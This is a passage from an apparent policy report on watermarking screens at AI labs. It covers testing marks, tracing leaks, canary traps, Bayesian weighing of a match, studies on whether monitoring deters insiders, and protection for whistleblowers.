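For a visible mark, the tester should log in under several accounts and check that each user's real name or ID appears. She should then open a single remote application, play a full-screen video, share the session with a colleague and connect with an old version of the software, because commercial marks tend to disappear in these situations. If the mark is a QR code, she should also scan it from a photograph and find the user in the logs.

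The lab should test readability separately, with the people who will work under the mark all day. They can look for errors in similar pieces of code with the mark on and off, while someone records their speed and the errors they miss. Small symbols need particular attention because the mark could obscure them. Each dot in Microsoft's QR codes is four pixels wide by default, which is bigger than a decimal point in 13-pixel text, and a misplaced decimal point changes a learning rate tenfold.

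If researchers use AI assistants that read the screen, the test should include them. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025) offers a sound method. It compares marks in the centre, in a corner and scattered across the page, and keeps their total area, colour and transparency the same so that any difference in the assistant's answers comes from the marks' position.

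A mark that slows 100 researchers by 1 per cent costs the lab about $1 million a year, at the earlier assumption of $1 million a year per researcher. Citrix warns that its mark significantly increases network traffic and processor use, so a lab that caps session data would have to remeasure how much data normal work uses with the mark on. Microsoft recommends adjusting the opacity and leaving the other settings alone. The best opacity is the lowest at which the mark still passes the photograph test, and it may differ between light and dark themes.

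## Tracing a leak and judging whether watermarks deter

A watermark identifies only an account, so the lab still has to work out who was using it. A leaked photograph may contain a readable mark, but if the leaker retyped text or described an idea, the investigator has only the content and the lab's own records.

### From a leaked item to a name

Suppose the photograph of a training configuration from the earlier example turns up on a public forum. The investigator should save the image exactly as posted and look for a copy closer to the original, because each round of compression can weaken a hidden mark. She should then read any visible mark, straighten the picture, and run the decoder to check for a hidden one. If the lab uses both kinds of mark and they disagree, someone may have pasted one in.

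Suppose the hidden mark in a leaked picture decodes to user 5,731 at 14.07 on 3 March. The viewing logs should show that this account had the leaked page open at that minute. The picture may also contain other evidence of the time, such as a clock in the corner of the desktop or the latest line of a training log. If the logs show the account in a different file, either the decoder misread the mark or somebody forged it, and the investigator should stop treating user 5,731 as the suspect.

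If everything agrees, she knows which session showed the page. To find out who was using the laptop, she needs the network address it connected from, the building-entry records for that afternoon and a list of the session's other activity around that time. An email sent from the session at 14.05, about something only the account holder was working on, would be good evidence that the account holder was there.

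If the settings appear as typed text, the investigator starts with everyone who opened the page. Ordinary revisions to the page can shorten that list. If the lab changed the batch size on 10 March and the leaked text has the old value, whoever copied it probably read the page before then. If 50 people have opened the page but only 18 did so before the change, the other 32 become much less likely suspects, though one of them could have seen the old value in a presentation.

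When a leak describes an idea in words, the investigator can only work out what the source must have known. Suppose a news article combines findings from two teams. If 40 people know the first finding, 30 know the second and six know both, she would start with those six. But two people might each have told the reporter one finding, or another company might have made the same discovery.

### Canary traps

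A canary trap gives each reader a slightly different version of the content, so the lab can trace a leaked copy to its source even after someone retypes it. If k details each have two versions, there are 2ᵏ different copies, so six details are enough for 50 readers. For example, a small trap that varies three settings in a training recipe gives eight copies.

| Setting | Version 0 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
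| Warm-up steps | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| Final learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.0000021 |
| Steps between saved checkpoints | 500 | 512 |

The reader with code 101 sees 2,050 warm-up steps, a final learning rate of 0.000002 and a checkpoint every 512 steps. A leaked recipe with those three values points to her copy. If the leak omits the checkpoint setting, it matches the copies of two readers, 100 and 101.

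Readers who compare copies can defeat the trap. The readers with codes 101 and 110 would notice that their last two settings differ, and could publish a mixture with the code 100, which would incriminate an innocent colleague. Leaving some codes unissued reduces this risk. Twelve altered settings give 4,096 codes, and if the lab issues only 50 of them at random, a mixture of two copies matches one of the other 48 readers about 1 per cent of the time. However, few recipes have twelve settings that a lab could safely alter.

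The lab also has to work with wrong numbers in its own documents. Fifty extra warm-up steps would rarely matter in a long training run, but a researcher trying to explain why two runs behaved differently could waste days on a difference the security team had planted. The lab could run its jobs with the true values and alter only the displayed copy, but its researchers would then be reasoning from false numbers. Changing only the wording of comments would be harmless, but someone who retypes or describes a recipe is likely to leave out the comments and keep the numbers, which the lab's researchers need to be accurate.

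Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place canary traps at their fourth security level for insights, under the heading "deliberate misinformation". In their examples, the lab alters training recipes, parameter settings and internal documents, then watches for the altered versions outside authorised channels. The same level includes unique markers in each user's or team's copy of critical data. They note that a canary may identify a group or compartment instead of a person. This may suit a research lab better, because four settings, each altered or left alone, are enough to distinguish ten compartments, and people who work together all see the same numbers.

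The best-known corporate example is disputed. In 2008, an employee of the carmaker Tesla leaked its cash balance to a blog. Elon Musk, its chief executive, later said that the company had sent everyone an apparently identical email, coded by putting one or two spaces between sentences. The Intercept (2022) notes that Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance gives a different account, in which Musk retyped the leaked letter in Word and printed it while searching for the source. The spacing code would work in principle, since an email of 20 sentences has 19 gaps, enough for more than half a million versions, but retyping would destroy it. Musk reportedly tried again later with individually altered memos, but this failed because the company's general counsel, who didn't know about the trap, forwarded his own copy to other employees.

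### What marks have uncovered in practice

Some of the best-documented tracings involve screeners, the individually marked advance copies of films that studios send to awards voters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) describes how the FBI analysed films that had appeared online and found a hidden mark identifying individual tapes. Most of the films listed had gone to Carmine Caridi, an actor and member of the academy that awards the Oscars. The FBI found that for at least three years Caridi had supplied about 60 films a year to Russell William Sprague, whom it arrested. The mark identified Caridi as the recipient, and ordinary detective work then led the FBI to Sprague, who had the copying equipment.

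Caridi's copy of one leaked film had both visible and hidden marks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Screener Ends Up on the Internet*, so the visible marks did not stop the leak. The academy later expelled him. Marks also helped convict two men after screeners from late 2008 leaked. But leaks remained common. MESA, a media industry group, cites a count that found 34 of 36 Oscar-nominated films on pirate sites in 2015. We can't tell whether the marks prevented any leaks without knowing how many films would have leaked unmarked.

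Users can also find and read a hidden mark if it is badly protected. In 2012, players of the online game World of Warcraft discovered that its screenshots contained an account name, a timestamp and details of the game server. They took the program apart, found the code that added the mark and ruled out image compression as the cause of the pattern (SiliconANGLE, 2012). Caoili (2012) reported for the trade site Game Developer that the game's developer, Blizzard, had been marking screenshots for years without telling players, and that the players who found the marks said hackers could easily decrypt them. PC Gamer added that the mark disappeared at the highest image-quality setting. The episode is not evidence that Blizzard ever caught anyone with a mark.

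The evidence that a hidden mark traced a leak at the Chinese technology company Alibaba is weaker still. SpringMeng says in the blog post *When a Screenshot Gets You Caught* that the mark identified the employee who leaked a screenshot of an internal script in 2016. Sixth Tone's *Dark Side of the Mooncake* confirms that Alibaba dismissed four engineers that September, but for writing software to rig an internal sale of mooncakes, not for leaking a screenshot.

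TSMC's case against the engineer who photographed his remote session is closer to a lab's situation. That case relied on a session recording instead of a watermark, so a lab with good recordings might gain less from a watermark than one with only a list of logins.

### How strong a match is

In December 2015, investigators traced a pirated copy of *The Hateful Eight* to a screener for Andrew Kosove, joint head of the film company Alcon Entertainment. TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated 'Hateful Eight' Screener to Alcon Executive* reports that Kosove said he had never received the disc. An office assistant had signed for it, according to Engadget's *Leaked 'Hateful Eight' DVD screener linked to Hollywood exec* (2015), so others could have taken it. Fortune (2015) reported that the pirate group said it got the film "from a guy on the street". Investigators may therefore have read the watermark correctly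 and still traced the leak to the wrong man.

William Kyle Morarity, who copied *The Revenant*, was not an intended recipient either. He took screeners without permission while working on a studio lot and uploaded them from home, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California. More than a million people downloaded the film.

A watermark could also point to the wrong person in a lab. If an engineer shares her screen with 20 people in a meeting, a photograph any of them takes may contain her mark. A colleague could borrow her password, as one of the TSMC engineers did, or someone could copy her mark onto another picture.

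Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these possibilities:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | she leaked it) / P(match | someone else leaked it)

Suppose 50 people opened the leaked page and only the watermark distinguishes them, so the odds that a particular engineer leaked it start at 1 to 49. Suppose also that nine leakers in ten use their own session, and the tenth borrows one at random from the other 49 people. If she leaked the page, the chance that the watermark matches her account is 0.9. If someone else did, it is 0.1/49, or about 1 in 490. The first chance is 441 times the second, so a match raises the odds to 441 to 49, or 9 to 1, which is a 90 per cent chance that she is the leaker.

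A lab that looked only at the decoder's false-match rate, one in 2,900 in the earlier example, would be far too confident. That rate counts misread marks but not borrowed sessions, which account for all the doubt here.

The probability that she leaked the page is much lower if her account was easy to borrow. Suppose she had given her password to her team, so that half of all borrowed sessions used her account. The chance of a match if someone else leaked the page rises to 0.05. The odds that she did it are then 18 to 49, a probability of 27 per cent. A second photograph with her mark would add little, because somebody with her password could have taken both.

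Evidence about the person is more useful. If her physical security key unlocked the session, and that is 20 times as likely if she was the leaker as if she was not, the odds that she was rise from 18:49 to 360:49, a probability of 88 per cent. These numbers are assumptions, and a lab will rarely know the true values well. Writing them down still forces the investigator to ask how else the mark could have got there, preferably before accusing anyone.

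### Evidence on deterrence

A watermark could be worth having even if the lab never decodes one, as long as it discourages leaks. The evidence that watermarks deter leaking is indirect, because the relevant studies test other kinds of warning and monitoring.

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for hackers to break into, some of which showed intruders a warning. One experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the other recorded 3,768 on 502. The warning shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Shorter intrusions would hinder someone who needed days to copy model weights but would make little difference to someone photographing a screen.

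Later trials were less encouraging. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested a message telling intruders that the system was under continuous surveillance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime prevention programmes, reports that across 660 computers and 2,942 intrusions, the message had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands on their first visit or came back. A third trial found no effect on whether they explored the system or changed file permissions. CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective".

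Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, includes cases in which warnings halved the number of accesses or flattened the trend in attacks.

The banner trials involved strangers breaking into university computers, who had little reason to think that anyone knew who they were. An employee who sees her own name on the screen has much more reason to think she could be identified. According to START, a research consortium on terrorism, Maimon also cautioned that the 2014 findings might not hold for government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated intruders. Frontier AI labs probably attract such intruders too.

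*Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015) tested the closest thing to a visible mark, the employee's own photograph on the screen. University staff saw different versions of a records system they used at work. They read about a colleague who broke the access rules, for instance by giving a woman her husband's academic transcript, and rated how likely they were to do the same. Seeing their own photograph slightly lowered their stated intention. The photograph's coefficient was −0.12, about half that of a notice that the system recorded their activity (−0.23). The average intention score was already only about 2 out of 20, so it had little room to fall.

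In a follow-up analysis, the photograph and the notice together reduced intention by less than the sum of their separate effects. A lab that already tells staff it records their sessions might therefore gain less from adding their names to the screen. The analysis was exploratory, and saying that you wouldn't look up a student's grades is very different from actually declining to sell a training recipe.

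*User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) reports a survey of 269 computer users at eight companies. Awareness of monitoring, security policies and training programmes was associated with a lower intention to misuse systems, but the expected severity of punishment had more effect than its expected certainty. A watermark mainly affects certainty, so if staff believe that the lab would quietly let a leaker resign, a better watermark may not deter many of them.

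The most persuasive evidence comes from restaurants, because it measures actual theft rather than what people say they would do. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software to detect theft by waiters. Each week, the software sent managers a report naming the employees behind the most blatant cases. The supplier installed it at different times for reasons unrelated to theft, so they could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting. Identifiable theft fell by 22 per cent, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, and came mostly from existing staff changing their behaviour.

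This shows that ordinary employees steal less when their employer can identify them. A watermark would probably deter them less than the software did, because the software found thefts as they happened and reported them every week. The lab learns nothing from a watermark until it obtains a copy of the picture.

### Who a mark is likely to deter

The chance that a mark identifies someone is roughly the chance that the lab sees the screenshot multiplied by the chance that it can read the mark. If a leaked screenshot has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the lab and the decoder works 80 per cent of the time, the chance of identification is 72 per cent. If the screenshot goes privately to a rival, the lab might have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, and the chance of identification falls to 4 per cent. These figures are assumed, but they show why the same mark could discourage one person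 and be irrelevant to another.

Careless staff are the easiest to influence. Someone about to post a screenshot in a public chat to ask for help may stop when she sees her name across it. An opportunist, who would copy something if it seemed safe, resembles the waiters in the restaurant study, and a visible mark gives him a reason to think copying is risky.

A person about to leave for a competitor is harder to deter. Dismissal no longer worries her much, though a lawsuit might, and she may intend to use the pictures privately in her new job. The lab would do better to combine the watermark with a reminder of her legal obligations and a review of her recent viewing when she gives notice. The framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already includes structured exit procedures at its second level.

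Watermarks deter state-directed agents least, because their pictures go to an intelligence service that won't publish them. These agents can also memorise material, as Ana Montes did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that planted operatives remain difficult to detect even at the fourth level, and the paper relies on compartments to limit what any one operative can take.

A determined copier who sees a visible mark also knows what to remove. She could photograph the training pipeline, turn the pictures into text and pass on only the text. The mark could then help show which session the photographs came from only if investigators found them on her phone.

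A hidden mark that staff don't know about avoids giving that warning, but it can't deter them. A reasonable compromise is to show a visible mark and tell staff that there is also a hidden one, without describing how it works. A lab shouldn't count on keeping the hidden mark secret anyway, since World of Warcraft players found the one in their screenshots.

### Whistleblowers

A watermark identifies someone exposing wrongdoing as well as it identifies a thief. Liu and Huang (2021) reported in *Alibaba fires the staffers who leaked the sexual assault allegations* that Alibaba had dismissed ten employees for making public a colleague's account of sexual assault, which she had posted on an internal forum. The company said they had broken its rules against exposing forum content. Global Voices reports that at least two social media platforms in China have added hidden marks that can trace users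 who share screenshots. People there often share screenshots on other platforms to make it harder for censors to find the original source.

Watermarks may deter whistleblowers more than thieves. A thief who wants a learning rate needs only the number, so she can discard the photograph. A researcher who tells a regulator that her lab ignored a failed safety test needs to prove that the document is real, and a photograph is much better proof than a retyped copy. If her name is visible in the corner of the photograph, she may decide to stay quiet.

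Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower reporting and protection at their second level, document watermarks at the third, and canary traps at the fourth. A lab that followed this order would give staff a safe way to report problems before it began marking screens. They also need to know that the channel exists and that the managers they are complaining about don't control it.

The lab should decide in advance who may run the decoder and for what. A workable rule would require approval from someone outside the affected team, limit decoding to leaks of technical secrets and keep a record of every use. The rule needs to explicitly exempt disclosures to regulators. Since 2016, US trade-secret law has protected people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. If a lab decoded a photograph sent to a regulator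 to find out who had complained, its security investigation could become evidence of retaliation.
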